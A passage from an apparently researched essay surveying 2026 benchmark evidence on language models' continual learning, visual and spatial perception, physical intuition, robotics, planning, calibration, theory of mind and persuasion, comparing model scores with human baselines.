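A system that scores 40 without its history and 55 with it, out of 100, has a gain of 15/60, or 25%.

The tasks came from six fields, including software engineering and disease forecasting. In one, a system answered 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with confusing labels, many of which changed halfway through. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gain, 25.4%, with its whole history in the context, and gained 18.2% with a notepad instead. GPT-5.4 gained about 20% with either its whole history or a separate memory program, but only 7.8% with a notepad. The uncertainty ranges of the leading systems overlap, so their exact order is uncertain. A common failure was to form a wrong belief early and keep it despite feedback.

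Li and colleagues compared newer models with people in October 2026. Both groups had to learn the hidden rules of 20 invented text games, playing each game five or ten times. The models' weights stayed fixed, but the models could save files between games. Improvement here means the average score in the last few games minus the average in the first few.

| Player | Best score | Average score | Improvement |
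|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | 23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 | 23.8 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 72.5 | 51.1 | 25.2 |
| People, top 1 | 84.3 | 53.5 | 21.6 |
| People, top 3 | 79.1 | 50.1 | 18.9 |
| People, top 5 | 75.1 | 47.1 | 17.1 |

Opus 5.5 had a higher average score than any of the human groups, and all three models improved at least as much as the people did. Li and colleagues emphasise that the top people scored higher than any model, but this holds only for the "top 1" row, and they chose the people in that row by their best scores, which favours the human side. Over a handful of games, a model with saved files can learn about as well as strong human players, although the people tried a wider variety of strategies and repeated themselves less.

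GPT-6 Astra succeeded more often when it kept its earlier work and feedback. In *Where is Physical RSI capability from?* (2026), it attempted six tasks over six rounds, with a new layout each time. In the last three rounds, it succeeded in 15 of 36 attempts with the saved material and in 3 of 36 when it started afresh each time.

Carrying a lesson over to a different problem is harder. *AhaBench* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on a mystery they had to solve by asking questions, with or without the solutions to six earlier mysteries. Only Qwen 3.6 Plus clearly benefited from the solutions, scoring 12.6 points higher out of 100. In another test, models saw an example problem and then had to do the same kind of computation on new inputs. Qwen solved 94% of the new problems after seeing an explanation and code for the example, but 6% after seeing only its answer. The other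 models also did much worse with the answer alone. The models could follow a method when it was explained, but usually could not work it out for themselves. These models are older than those in the table, and newer ones may do better.

The test in *Continual Learning Exam* is more like a job. Experts from various professions wrote 120 tasks, each a series of five assignments, with later ones building on earlier ones. Claude Opus 5, which could keep notes throughout, passed 47.7% of the assignments and completed all five in 23.3% of the tasks. It's hard to say how much of this reflects learning, because the researchers did not also test the model with its notes erased before each task, and because an assignment counted as passed only if it met every criterion, about 27 on average.

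There is much less evidence about learning over weeks. Cheng and colleagues also had models run a vending business for a simulated year, and Claude Opus 4.6 completed all five of its runs with an average profit of $2,834. But it saw only the current state of the business and up to eight summaries of recent events, so it could succeed without remembering the year. In *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a small model learned from a user's reactions for 14 days. In one version, all five runs scored lower on day 14 than on day 7. When a separate, unchanging model interpreted the reactions, the small model learned more slowly but did not decline, though with so few runs the difference could be due to chance.

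### Whether deployed systems change with use

In January 2026, Transformer reported that companies still froze the weights of their leading models on release. In October, *Continual Learning Exam* described Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Codex as relying on stored memories and skills.

Companies can, however, retrain a model on records of how people used it. Datawizz (2026) announced a service that turns users' corrections, complaints and other signals into training examples and checks each new version before release. If a support worker edits a suggested reply, the edit becomes an example for the next round of training. The weights therefore change because of use, but in batches that the developer approves. The announcement includes no evidence of how well this works.

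Companies have good reasons to be cautious about letting models learn after release. Users could deliberately teach racist views to a model that learned from every conversation. IBM quotes Goodhart's point that customers trust a model partly because it behaves today as it did yesterday, and Tablan and colleagues note that each update would need new safety checks. Today's products have frozen weights partly by choice, so frozen weights alone don't show that a language model could never learn continually. Anthropic's Sholto Douglas predicted that somebody would solve the problem "in a satisfying way" during 2026. Forgetting remains the main technical obstacle, and the strongest results from the newest models so far come from systems that save text without changing the weights.

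## Perception, space and the physical world

Saved notes work best for knowledge that can be put into words. A model can note that a traveller prefers aisle seats, but a note does not help it see that the last free seat has a broken armrest. Children and animals see, find their way and handle objects with little or no language, so sceptics expect language models to be weakest at these tasks.

### How a picture enters a language model

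A language model works on vectors, so engineers can give it a picture by turning the picture into vectors. *Augmenting Orbital Debris Identification with Neo4j-Enabled Graph-Based Retrieval-Augmented Generation* describes how LLaVA does this. LLaVA joins a vision encoder, CLIP, to the language model LLaMA:

1. Software cuts the picture into equal squares, called patches. A picture of 336 × 336 pixels gives 24 × 24 = 576 patches of 14 × 14 pixels.
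2. CLIP turns each patch into a vector, *v*, which encodes features such as shape and texture.
3. A small extra layer converts *v* into the format of the language model's own token vectors by calculating *vW* + *b*. Training sets the numbers in *W* and *b*.
4. The software puts the converted vectors in front of the user's question, and the language model processes the whole sequence together.

Many systems shrink an image before processing it, which can remove detail. Janus-Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, takes in images of 384 × 384 pixels, which *Object Detection in Computer Vision* describes as a limit on fine detail. If a square photograph 3,840 pixels wide is shrunk to that size, each remaining pixel replaces 100 original ones, and a distant power line may blend into the sky.

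What the encoder preserves also depends on its training. CLIP learned by matching pictures with their captions. A caption such as "two dogs on a beach" leaves out the curve of each dog's tail, so the training did little to make CLIP preserve that detail. In this design, the encoder also finishes encoding the picture before the language model processes the question, whereas a person asked about the tail can look at it again.

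LLaVA is an expanded language model only in the broadest sense, that of a system with an added part, because CLIP was trained separately. Other models come closer to a single network that learns from more than text. The Chinese company Moonshot says it trained Kimi K2.5 on 15 trillion mixed visual and text tokens (Mehta, 2026, *China's Moonshot releases a new open-source model Kimi K2.5*). If such a model sees well, that supports the view that one general method can learn both vision and language, but not the stronger view that text is enough, because the model learned to see from pictures.

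### Tests that children pass

*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses 388 picture puzzles that need little language or knowledge. The puzzles are based on textbooks for children under 12 and tests of visual development. Sixteen adults with university degrees completed all the puzzles. The models tested could reason at length before answering.

| Task | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | GPT-5.2 |
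|---|---|---|---|
| Solving a maze | 95.0% | 30.0% | 15.0% |
| Finding the same figure | 80.0% | 14.7% | 8.8% |
| Counting the blocks in a 3D pile | 100% | 20.5% | 15.9% |
| Imagining folded paper | 95.8% | 50.0% | 45.8% |
| Choosing how an object looks from another side | 93.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Completing a logical pattern | 100% | 67.9% | 67.9% |
| **All 388 puzzles** | **94.1%** | **49.7%** | **34.4%** |

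Children did a version with 20 puzzles. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* gives scores read from the researchers' chart: about 40% for three-year-olds, 45% for Gemini and 65% for six-year-olds. These figures are rough because each age group had 20 children, all from one school population.

Chen, Xie and colleagues think the models fail because they turn shapes into words. In one puzzle, three tangled lines lead from pieces of rubbish to coloured bins. A person can solve it by following each line by eye. Gemini described a route down the left side and along the bottom, but it switched lines at a crossing and swapped two of the bins.

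If models failed these puzzles only because they had to use words, a model that could draw its answer should do better. The researchers tested three image generators on 280 of the puzzles. The best got 18.3% right, and none solved any of the mazes. These models were different and were scored differently, so the result doesn't refute the explanation, but it suggests that the difficulty arises before the model puts anything into words.

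The BabyVision gap then shrank within months. A table from Moonshot, reproduced by ProPakistani, gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 90.5%, GPT-5.6 Sol 88.9% and Moonshot's Kimi K3 85.7%. These models could write and run Python programs to enlarge part of a picture, compare pixels or search a maze for a path. Moonshot is comparing its own product with its rivals, so independent figures would be better. If the scores are right, the best systems nearly match adults on these puzzles, though perhaps by methods that three-year-olds don't use.

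The same help doesn't work everywhere. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) includes 17 tasks designed to require looking at a picture repeatedly, so one description made at the start is not enough. Three people averaged 96.1%. GPT-5.5 solved 10.6% and scored zero on 11 of the tasks, and Claude Fable 5, which had done so well on BabyVision, solved 3.5%. Three people are a small sample, but the gap is so large that this hardly matters. Much of the gap remained when the models wrote their own vision programs. Such programs often go wrong on realistic pictures, and a model has to see well to notice the mistake.

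Newer models also perform unevenly across visual tasks. *HumanSightBench* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra. The best scores were 90% on one set of basic recognition questions, 68.9% on recognising contours and only 27.5% on counting.

### Turning objects and finding the way

In a mental rotation test, a person sees a 3D shape and has to pick out a rotated copy of it from several shapes. *Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?* (Ramakrishnan, Wijmans and colleagues, 2024) included this test among 15 tasks taken from research on humans and animals. People got 78.5% right and the best model, GPT-4o, got 33.3%, compared with 25% for guessing.

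The researchers also showed the models a video of a walk through a building or similar space and asked about its layout. People pointed correctly from one landmark to another 82.8% of the time, compared with 32.0% for GPT-4o. When the models had to find a shortcut themselves, the best scored 6.4 out of 100 on a measure that rewards reaching the goal by a short path.

These models are now two years old, so their scores are out of date. But the researchers also presented most of the tasks as text, with grids of characters in place of pictures, and that comparison is still useful. In one memory task, the player has to repeat the order in which blocks light up. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 56.5% right with pictures and 97.5% with text, while people got 100% with either. So its main problem on that task was with the pictures, not with remembering positions. Text helped much less with rotation. Even though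 the text version used flat shapes and simpler turns, the best model got only 41.9% right, while people got 90%. The vision encoder can't explain that failure, which suggests that the models also lacked a good way to transform a shape they had taken in correctly.

### Judging what will fall and what is impossible

Schulze Buschoff, Akata and colleagues tested five models on classic psychology experiments in *Visual cognition in multimodal large language models* (2023; journal version January 2025). In the first experiment, the models judged from photographs whether towers of wooden blocks were stable. GPT-4V and Claude 3 did slightly better than guessing, although Claude 3's advantage could have been chance.

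People did not do very well either, with 65.6% correct. Predictions about which towers would fall give stronger evidence of a difference between the models and people. The average human judgement accounted for about 35% of the variation in individual people's answers, while GPT-4V's answers accounted for about 7%. GPT-4V was therefore wrong about different towers than people were, which makes it a poor model of human judgement even where its accuracy is not far below theirs.

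The causal tasks gave mixed results. GPT-4V and a small model, Fuyu, came close to human accuracy when asked how many blocks would fall if one were removed from a pile. When asked how responsible one block was for holding up the others, every model except GPT-4V gave the same rating each time. In another task, models saw two balls collide in front of a gate and were asked whether ball B would have gone through if ball A had not been there. GPT-4V agreed completely, whatever the picture showed.

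The last set of tasks tested intuitive psychology. An astronaut crosses some kinds of ground, avoids others and picks up certain packages, and people can infer from her route what she finds tiring and what she wants. The models' answers about how tiring she finds each kind of ground had almost no relation to people's answers.

Tenenbaum contrasts these results with a program by Peter Battaglia and Jessica Hamrick, which builds a three-dimensional model of a tower from the picture and roughly simulates the physics of the next few moments. It predicted people's judgements closely without any training on which towers fall. This supports the idea that people imagine the fall. However, all five language models in the comparison date from 2024 or earlier.

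Surprise can also be a sign of physical understanding. Babies tend to look longer at an event that seems impossible, such as an object vanishing behind a screen. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) explains how researchers adapt this to machines. A model predicts what comes next in a film, and the size of its error serves as a measure of surprise. The model passes an item if its error is larger when a ball goes through a brick than when it bounces off.

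Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025), in *IntPhys 2*, tested models on realistic films made in sets of four. In one set, a silver ball rolls down a path that is either clear or blocked by a brick. Rolling straight on is possible on the clear path but impossible on the blocked one, so a model can't succeed by learning that one kind of motion is always wrong. Chatbots had to say whether each film was plausible.

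| | Original IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA (predicts video) | 98.3% | 53.8% |
| V-JEPA 2 (predicts video) | 87.2% | 57.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (language model with vision) | 56.4% | 55.6% |
| People | | 96.4% |

V-JEPA, an earlier version of the video model built on LeCun's architecture, was almost perfect on the original test's simple scenes but barely above chance (50%) on the new ones. Whatever it had learned about objects did not carry over to scenes with moving cameras, shadows and clutter.

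The scoring method slightly raises both the human and the model results. The human score is a majority vote of three people, and if their mistakes were independent, one person would score about 89%. Each model's score is the best of several runs, often about a dozen. Neither effect comes close to explaining the gap, but the models are from 2025 or earlier, and the BabyVision scores show that such a gap can shrink quickly.

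### From seeing to moving

A system can recognise an impossible event without being able to pick up a ball. Engineers can get movement from a language model by treating movements as another kind of token. In 2023, Google DeepMind's RT-2 did this with a network already trained on images and text. Its engineers divided each part of a movement, such as how far the hand moves left or how much the wrist turns, into 256 steps.

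Suppose that the hand can move up to 10 cm either way in one step, and a human demonstrator moved it 3 cm to the right. Numbered from 0 to 255, this is

(3 + 10) / 20 × 255 ≈ 166.

The network receives the camera picture and the instruction "pick up the apple", and is trained to output 166 along with the numbers for the other parts of the movement. The robot makes the movement and takes a new picture, and the network predicts the next movement.

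Training on images and text helped RT-2 handle unfamiliar situations, where it succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 32% for an earlier robot model. It could pick out a toy dinosaur when told to fetch the extinct animal, although no robot demonstration had taught it about extinction. But its developers found that web data gave it no new physical skills, so it could reach for objects only in ways that the demonstrations had covered.

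Later designs keep the pre-trained network and add a part that produces smooth bursts of movement, because a robot controlled one token at a time moves jerkily. The start-up Physical Intelligence built its model π0 this way and trained it on about 10,000 hours of robot data. In 2025 a successor tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data, though not reliably.

Progress by 2026 was real but narrow. Waymo's cars carried paying passengers without a driver, but they used a specialised system rather than a chatbot. According to Transformer, agents could simulate the results of their actions before moving, but still only for fairly short, specific tasks.

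Robots also seem to need far more practice than people do. A learner driver's 50 supervised hours come to about 1,500 miles at 30 miles an hour, while Waymo's system has driven 200 million miles, more than 130,000 times as far. However, Waymo's total overstates the practice its system needed to become competent, because much of the distance comes from trips it made after it could already drive.

At 14 waking hours a day, the learner spent about 82,000 hours seeing and moving in the sixteen years before learning to drive. V-JEPA 2 trained on a million hours of video, about twelve times as much, and its robot recordings last about as long as the learner's driving practice. A large store of earlier experience may therefore explain part of why people learn new movements so quickly. But the learner could drive through a city after that practice, while people still had to set V-JEPA 2's subgoals.

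### Whether a mind needs a body

Some philosophers and cognitive scientists think these weaknesses all arise because thought depends on having a body and senses. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad compared a system that has only symbols to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Every definition leads to more Chinese words, so the learner never finds out what any of them refer to. At some point, the argument goes, words must connect to things a person has seen, touched or done. In its strong form, the argument implies that a system without senses and a body can't understand anything.

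People who have been blind from birth are the best evidence against that form. They reason normally and can mentally rotate shapes. In 1976 Gloria Marmor and Larry Zaback asked blind people to feel two shapes and say whether they were the same. People took longer to answer the further one shape was turned from the other, as sighted people do when they compare pictures. Mental rotation therefore doesn't require vision, although it may still require experience of space.

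Blind people also know a good deal about colour and sight. Marina Bedny and her colleagues found that people born blind distinguish words such as "peek", "stare" and "sparkle" much as sighted people do. In a 2021 study, her group asked blind and sighted people about invented objects on an imaginary island. Both groups expected two gems of the same kind to share a colour, and the colour of things like cars to vary. So the blind participants understood why some things have a typical colour and others don't, which takes more than memorising that bananas are yellow. They must have learned much of this from what people say.

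Text contains a great deal of information about the visible world. The study *High-level visual representations in the human brain* compared brain activity in people looking at pictures with the vectors that language models produced from captions of those pictures. The vectors matched activity in the higher visual areas, although the models were trained only on text. The captions came from people who had looked at the pictures, so the match doesn't amount to sight.

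A weaker version of the argument still holds. Blind people can hear, touch and move, so their abilities show that a mind can do without vision, but not that it can do without every sense. The blind participants in Bedny's studies also agreed less with sighted people about the colours of particular things, which suggests that language conveys some facts about appearance poorly.

Xu and colleagues compared language models' ratings of thousands of words with people's. The models' ratings were close to people's for qualities such as how pleasant a thing is, less close for how it looks or smells, and least close for which parts of the body people use with it. Models trained on images did better on the visual qualities. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, value this method because it helps distinguish what people learn through language from what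 they learn through their senses.

This fits Arbib and Cuccio's view that words depend on the body to different degrees. The literal sense of "grasp" depends on having hands, while "justice" depends mostly on stories and arguments. Many words, such as "milk", lie in between. A child first knows milk as something she drinks, and may learn much later, from an explanation, that it comes from mammals. On this account, a model trained on text should understand "justice" better than "grasp", and adding pictures should help with "milk" more than with either.

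Knowledge about a sense can also be slow to connect with the sense itself. In 2011 Richard Held, Pawan Sinha and colleagues studied five children and teenagers in India who had been blind from birth until surgeons treated them. Soon after the operation, they could tell shapes apart by sight and by touch, but they could hardly pick out by sight a shape they had only felt. Those the researchers retested had learned to do so within days, just from everyday use of their eyes. A language model with a newly attached camera has to learn a similar connection, and so far that has taken millions of captioned pictures.

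## Planning, self-monitoring and understanding other people

People often write about their plans, their doubts and what they think other people intend, but seldom about how they recognise a cup. A network trained on text is therefore more likely to learn to plan, judge its own knowledge and understand people than to learn to see. Tests of these abilities have produced impressive results, but also mistakes that few adults would make.

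### Switching rules

Executive functions are the abilities that keep behaviour directed at a goal. Burnell and colleagues list them as planning, inhibition and cognitive flexibility. Inhibition means holding back a habitual response. Psychologists test it by printing the word "red" in green ink and asking people to name the ink colour, which is hard because reading the word is automatic. Flexibility means changing approach when the old one stops working. The usual test is card sorting, which Baldo and colleagues gave to their stroke patients.

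In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) tested 10 models and 11 people on a version of card sorting. The hidden rule is to match by colour, shape or number, and it changes after five correct matches in a row. The score for each rule is 5 divided by the number of guesses the player needed, so a player who makes three wrong guesses and then five right ones scores 5/8, or about 0.63.

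People averaged 0.78, or 0.84 when they could see their earlier moves, as the models always could. The best models reached the human range, and more of them did so here than on tests of abstract patterns or spatial memory. When weaker models sorted pictures of cards, most of their errors came after they had found the rule. They stopped following it or went back to a rule that the feedback had ruled out.

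Card sorting is a famous test, so descriptions of it are probably in models' training data and may lead them to predict that the rule will change. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) hid the change inside ordinary office work. An agent handled 90 scheduling requests using three groups of tools that did the same job. Only one group worked reliably at any time, and the reliable group could change after requests 15, 40 and 65. The agent had to detect any change from the tools' failures.

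Ye measured accuracy by multiplying the shares of calls that went to the working group after each change. If half the calls go to the working group after one change and half after the next, accuracy is 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%.

| Model | Requests completed after the first switch to a never-used group | Accuracy, normal instructions | Accuracy, told to switch after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 87% | 14% | 86% |
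| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 66% | 38% | 74% |
| MiMo V2.5 | 60% | 13% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 39% | 25% | 32% |

GPT-5.5 was more flexible than its 14% suggests. It usually called the working tools together with broken ones, which was wasteful but completed the task. Once Ye told it to reuse whatever had worked last and to switch after a failure, it nearly always chose the right group. GPT-5.5 could therefore switch, but it needed advice that most office workers would not. The same advice barely helped the two weakest models. Ye ran each model only eight times with this advice, so the exact figures are uncertain.

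### Games that call for a change of plan

Google DeepMind's contest for new tests, run with the data-science site Kaggle, had a track for executive functions. In *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, zxsimon describes Turn Bench, one of the winning entries, which zxsimon made with a partner.

In its farm games, the player either gathers resources each turn or spends several turns building a farm that will produce them later. The goal changes partway through. In one game, a Claude Haiku model put five days into a farm it could no longer finish in time. It wrote that this was "a critical mistake", concluded "I must finish what I started", and went on building.

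In the battle games, the player has to discover which creature beats which. Qwen3-30B found its best match-up on the third turn, then rechecked the worse ones for about ten turns. By the time it settled on a choice, the game had reversed the creatures' strengths, and it then explored too little.

Five people tried the battle games and found them easy. But people also keep putting money into failing investments, so the farm mistake is one that humans make too. Both examples come from small models, and zxsimon describes individual games rather than reporting failure rates. zxsimon also concedes that Turn Bench doesn't closely resemble real work and that its results are unstable when the wording of the prompt changes.

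Another entrant, Lothian, in *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026*, asked models to assign employees to shifts in problems of increasing size. Lothian scored each timetable from 0 to 100 against the best possible one, which a separate program had calculated. The average score fell from 81.5 on the smallest problems to 28.6 on the largest, and the score of the leading model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, fell from 100 to 53.8. This decline shows a limit on models' planning, but it doesn't show that people plan better, because the largest problems had up to 3,360 slots and few people could fill so many well without software.

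### Sixteen-hour tasks

Results from software work look far stronger. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, found that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks that take people at least 16 hours about half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks, of which there are more than a hundred, and averages the times of those who succeed.
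2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time a task takes people. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which this chance is one half.

A time horizon describes how hard tasks are by how long they take people, and agents usually finish them several times faster. An agent does not have an even chance of success on every task at its time horizon. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

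METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, probably because few of them are that long. Its earlier tasks ranged from one second to 16 hours, according to *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). Beyond the longest tasks, the horizon is estimated by extending the fitted curve, and small changes in the data can change the estimate a lot.

Suppose an agent completes 80% of 8-hour tasks and 70% of 16-hour tasks, the longest in the test. A standard curve through these two points puts its time horizon, the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%, at about 48 hours. If it had completed 72% of the 16-hour tasks, the estimate would be about 70 hours. Because such a small difference changes the estimate so much, "at least 16 hours" is a safer claim than any exact figure.

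The result also covers only some kinds of work, mainly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained, and a program can usually check the work. The professionals whose times served as the human baseline were new to each problem, so someone who already knew the project would often be faster. METR also found that agents did worse on messier tasks and scored substantially lower when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks.

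Still, a model can hardly do such work without some control over its own behaviour. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's paper on the method, attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. Claude Haiku failed to adapt to a mistake on its farm.

But a task that takes a person two days may need less planning from a model. METR notes that agents often write code all at once when people would build it step by step. The horizon therefore measures a mixture of planning, knowledge and speed. Together with the games, it suggests that models can plan and change course, but unreliably. They do this best in software, where developers can train them on many problems whose answers a program can check.

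### Knowing what one knows

A student uses metacognition, or self-monitoring, when she decides that she doesn't understand a chapter well enough and reads it again. Psychologists often test it by giving people quiz questions and asking how sure they are of each answer. A person is well calibrated if her confidence matches how often she is right.

Suppose a model gives ten answers, each with 80% confidence. If it is well calibrated, about eight should be right. If only five are, it is overconfident by 80 − 50 = 30 percentage points. Even with only ten answers, a model that is really right 80% of the time would do this badly only about 3% of the time. If the same model gives ten more answers with 60% confidence and gets six right, the gap for that group is zero. The average gap over all twenty answers, called the expected calibration error, is 15 points.

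Good calibration alone does not show that a model can identify which of its answers are wrong. A model that assigns 50% confidence to every answer and gets half of them right has no calibration error. Useful self-monitoring also requires higher confidence in the right answers than in the wrong ones.

Pre-training encourages calibration because it heavily penalises confident mistakes. In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that large models' probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched their accuracy well when the questions were suitably formatted. But further training can undo this. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 found that, on one set of exam questions, the model's calibration error rose from below 1 percentage point after pre-training to about 7 percentage points after further training.

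Developers can also train a model to admit ignorance. In 2025 OpenAI compared two of its models on short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The newer model got about as many answers right as o4-mini but made far fewer mistakes, because it declined to answer more than half the questions. Most tests would still rank o4-mini higher, since they give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under those rules, guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it.

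zxsimon suggests using bets to find out what a model's confidence is worth. Suppose that a right answer wins £1, a wrong one costs £3, and declining costs nothing. If *p* is the chance of being right, answering pays on average when

*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × 3 > 0, so *p* > 75%.

A model that says it is 60% sure but answers anyway is not acting on its stated confidence. A tester can change the stakes to find the point at which the model starts declining to answer. This measures whether the model uses its self-knowledge, not just whether it can state a plausible number. The test assumes that the model is trying to win as much as possible, which may not be true.

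Reporting one's own internal states is a harder form of self-monitoring. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped soccer for rugby inside Claude, they showed that its reports can depend on its internal state. In 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic inserted the internal pattern for a concept into Claude and asked whether it detected an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best performers, detected and named the thought in only about 20% of trials, even under the most favourable settings.

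A model's explanation of its own methods can also be wrong. Earlier that year, Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One route through the network estimated the answer while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked Claude how it had done the sum, its explanation was that it had carried the one, the method taught in schools. People make similar mistakes about themselves. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported that shoppers tended to choose the rightmost of four identical pairs of stockings and then said they had chosen it for its quality.

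These results show that models have some self-knowledge. But they come from models from 2025 or earlier, and very few compare models with people on the same task. For now, the lack of tests is as big a problem as the models' unreliability.

### What Sally believes

Understanding other people includes working out what they want, feel and believe. Psychologists call this ability theory of mind, and their best-known measure of it is the false-belief test. In one version, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves. While she is away, Anne moves it to a box. Children are then asked where Sally will look when she comes back. The right answer is the basket, because Sally did not see the marble move. Children usually start to get this right at about four. Younger ones tend to say the box, where they know the marble is.

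Language models are trained on many versions of this story, so a correct answer may only reflect familiarity. In 2023 the psychologist Tomer Ullman changed details of the story so that the correct answer was different. In one version, a transparent bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate". A person looking at the bag can see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 predicted that she would believe it held chocolate.

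de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote 14 new stories based on Ullman's changes, in case newer models had seen the originals. Claude solved ten of them when it could reason at length before answering, and earned half of the available points without that reasoning. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it, and labels it "nike shoes" himself. Without extended reasoning, Claude first said that Jake would believe the label, then corrected itself when asked why.

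Every model, including GPT-5, failed on one kind of change. In the story Claude got wrong, Adu puts a flower *on* a chest and leaves for school. Lin moves the flower to a suitcase and goes out too. Claude called the story "a classic false belief task" and predicted that Adu would look for the flower on the chest. But the top of a chest is in plain view, so Adu would see at once that the flower was gone.

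de Haan and colleagues think the models fail because they can't picture the scene. Claude's own words suggest another reason, that it recognised the usual story and gave the usual answer. Both could be true, since a model that pictured the room would be less likely to be misled by the resemblance. There were only two stories of this kind, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier, so it is uncertain whether the newest models still make the mistake.

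Answering questions about people's beliefs is also different from using that understanding to act. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) gave models goals such as making a character, Liam, believe an object was in a room when it was not. The models had to move objects and direct characters between rooms so that each character saw only the right events. Forty people did the same tasks on a click-and-drag display after passing two simple ones that checked their understanding.

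GPT-5 succeeded on 80% of the 440 tasks that involved a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 48%, and people scored in between. When Sonnet only had to answer questions about the beliefs in a finished story, it passed 81% of the matching tasks, so it often understood a situation that it could not bring about. GPT-5 did about equally well on both kinds of task, but its results depended more on the story's setting, such as a hotel or a military base, than people's did.

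This is good evidence that the best models can work out and influence simple beliefs, though less consistently than people. But the task leaves out much of what understanding others involves, because the characters went wherever the player sent them and had no feelings or wishes to take into account.

### Persuading people without understanding them

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which first appeared in June 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues had real listeners discuss a British political issue by text with either a person or an AI system, without telling them which. The listeners rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which typically lasted 14 minutes. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. These debaters chose the issues, had paid time to prepare and competed for prizes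 of up to £1,000.

| Persuader | Average shift in opinion, compared with an unrelated chat |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| The best of 1,154 people in a persuasion contest | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | about 14 points |

The coaching let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but they still did not match it. In a separate experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with people who had an unrelated chat, those who talked to professional canvassers gave about 7 pence more, and those who talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave about 21 pence more.

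Most of the AI's advantage over the debaters seems to have come from how much it wrote and how quickly, so its persuasiveness does not necessarily mean that it understood its listeners. The AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared.

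The limit also cut the number of checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across all the groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. This is a correlation, so it doesn't prove that the claims themselves changed people's minds. A persuader who makes 37 claims may well hit on an argument that suits the listener, whereas one with time for only 12 has more reason to work out which ones to use.

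The slowed-down AI still matched some of the best debaters in the world, but it could have done so without understanding the listener, just as a well-written leaflet can change minds. Human persuaders who said they relied on stories, shared values or careful listening did no better than those who said they relied on facts, so tailoring an argument to the person apparently helped little in these conversations.

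The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned many of the listeners again five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Someone who understood a listener well might find an argument that the listener would still accept months later, but these studies did not test for that. A better test of understanding would allow each persuader only one claim, chosen after asking the listener a few questions, so that success depended on picking the right argument for that person.

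## Whether scale closed the gaps

Language models can now do many tasks that they failed at a few years ago, such as contest mathematics and simple tests of inferring what other people believe. Supporters of scaling see this progress as a sign that the gaps were temporary. Critics reply that developers did more than enlarge the network, so the progress shows that something else had to be added.

In 2024, Mahowald and colleagues gave an early version of the critics' reading. They argued that functional competence had grown less consistently with scale than formal competence, and that developers had therefore turned to further training and to adding tools. They also show how successive models completed the sentence "The meaning of life is". A network from the mid-2010s produced ungrammatical nonsense, GPT-2 produced grammatical sentences that made little sense, and GPT-3 and GPT-4 produced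 answers a person might have given. These samples are consistent with the claim that grammar came early and from pre-training. They can't show what made GPT-4 better than GPT-3, because OpenAI changed both the pre-training and the further training.

### Practice on problems with checkable answers

The biggest change since then is reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. It works roughly like this:

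1. The developer collects problems such as equations with known solutions, or programming tasks with tests that the code must pass.
2. The model makes several attempts at each problem and writes out its working.
3. A program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
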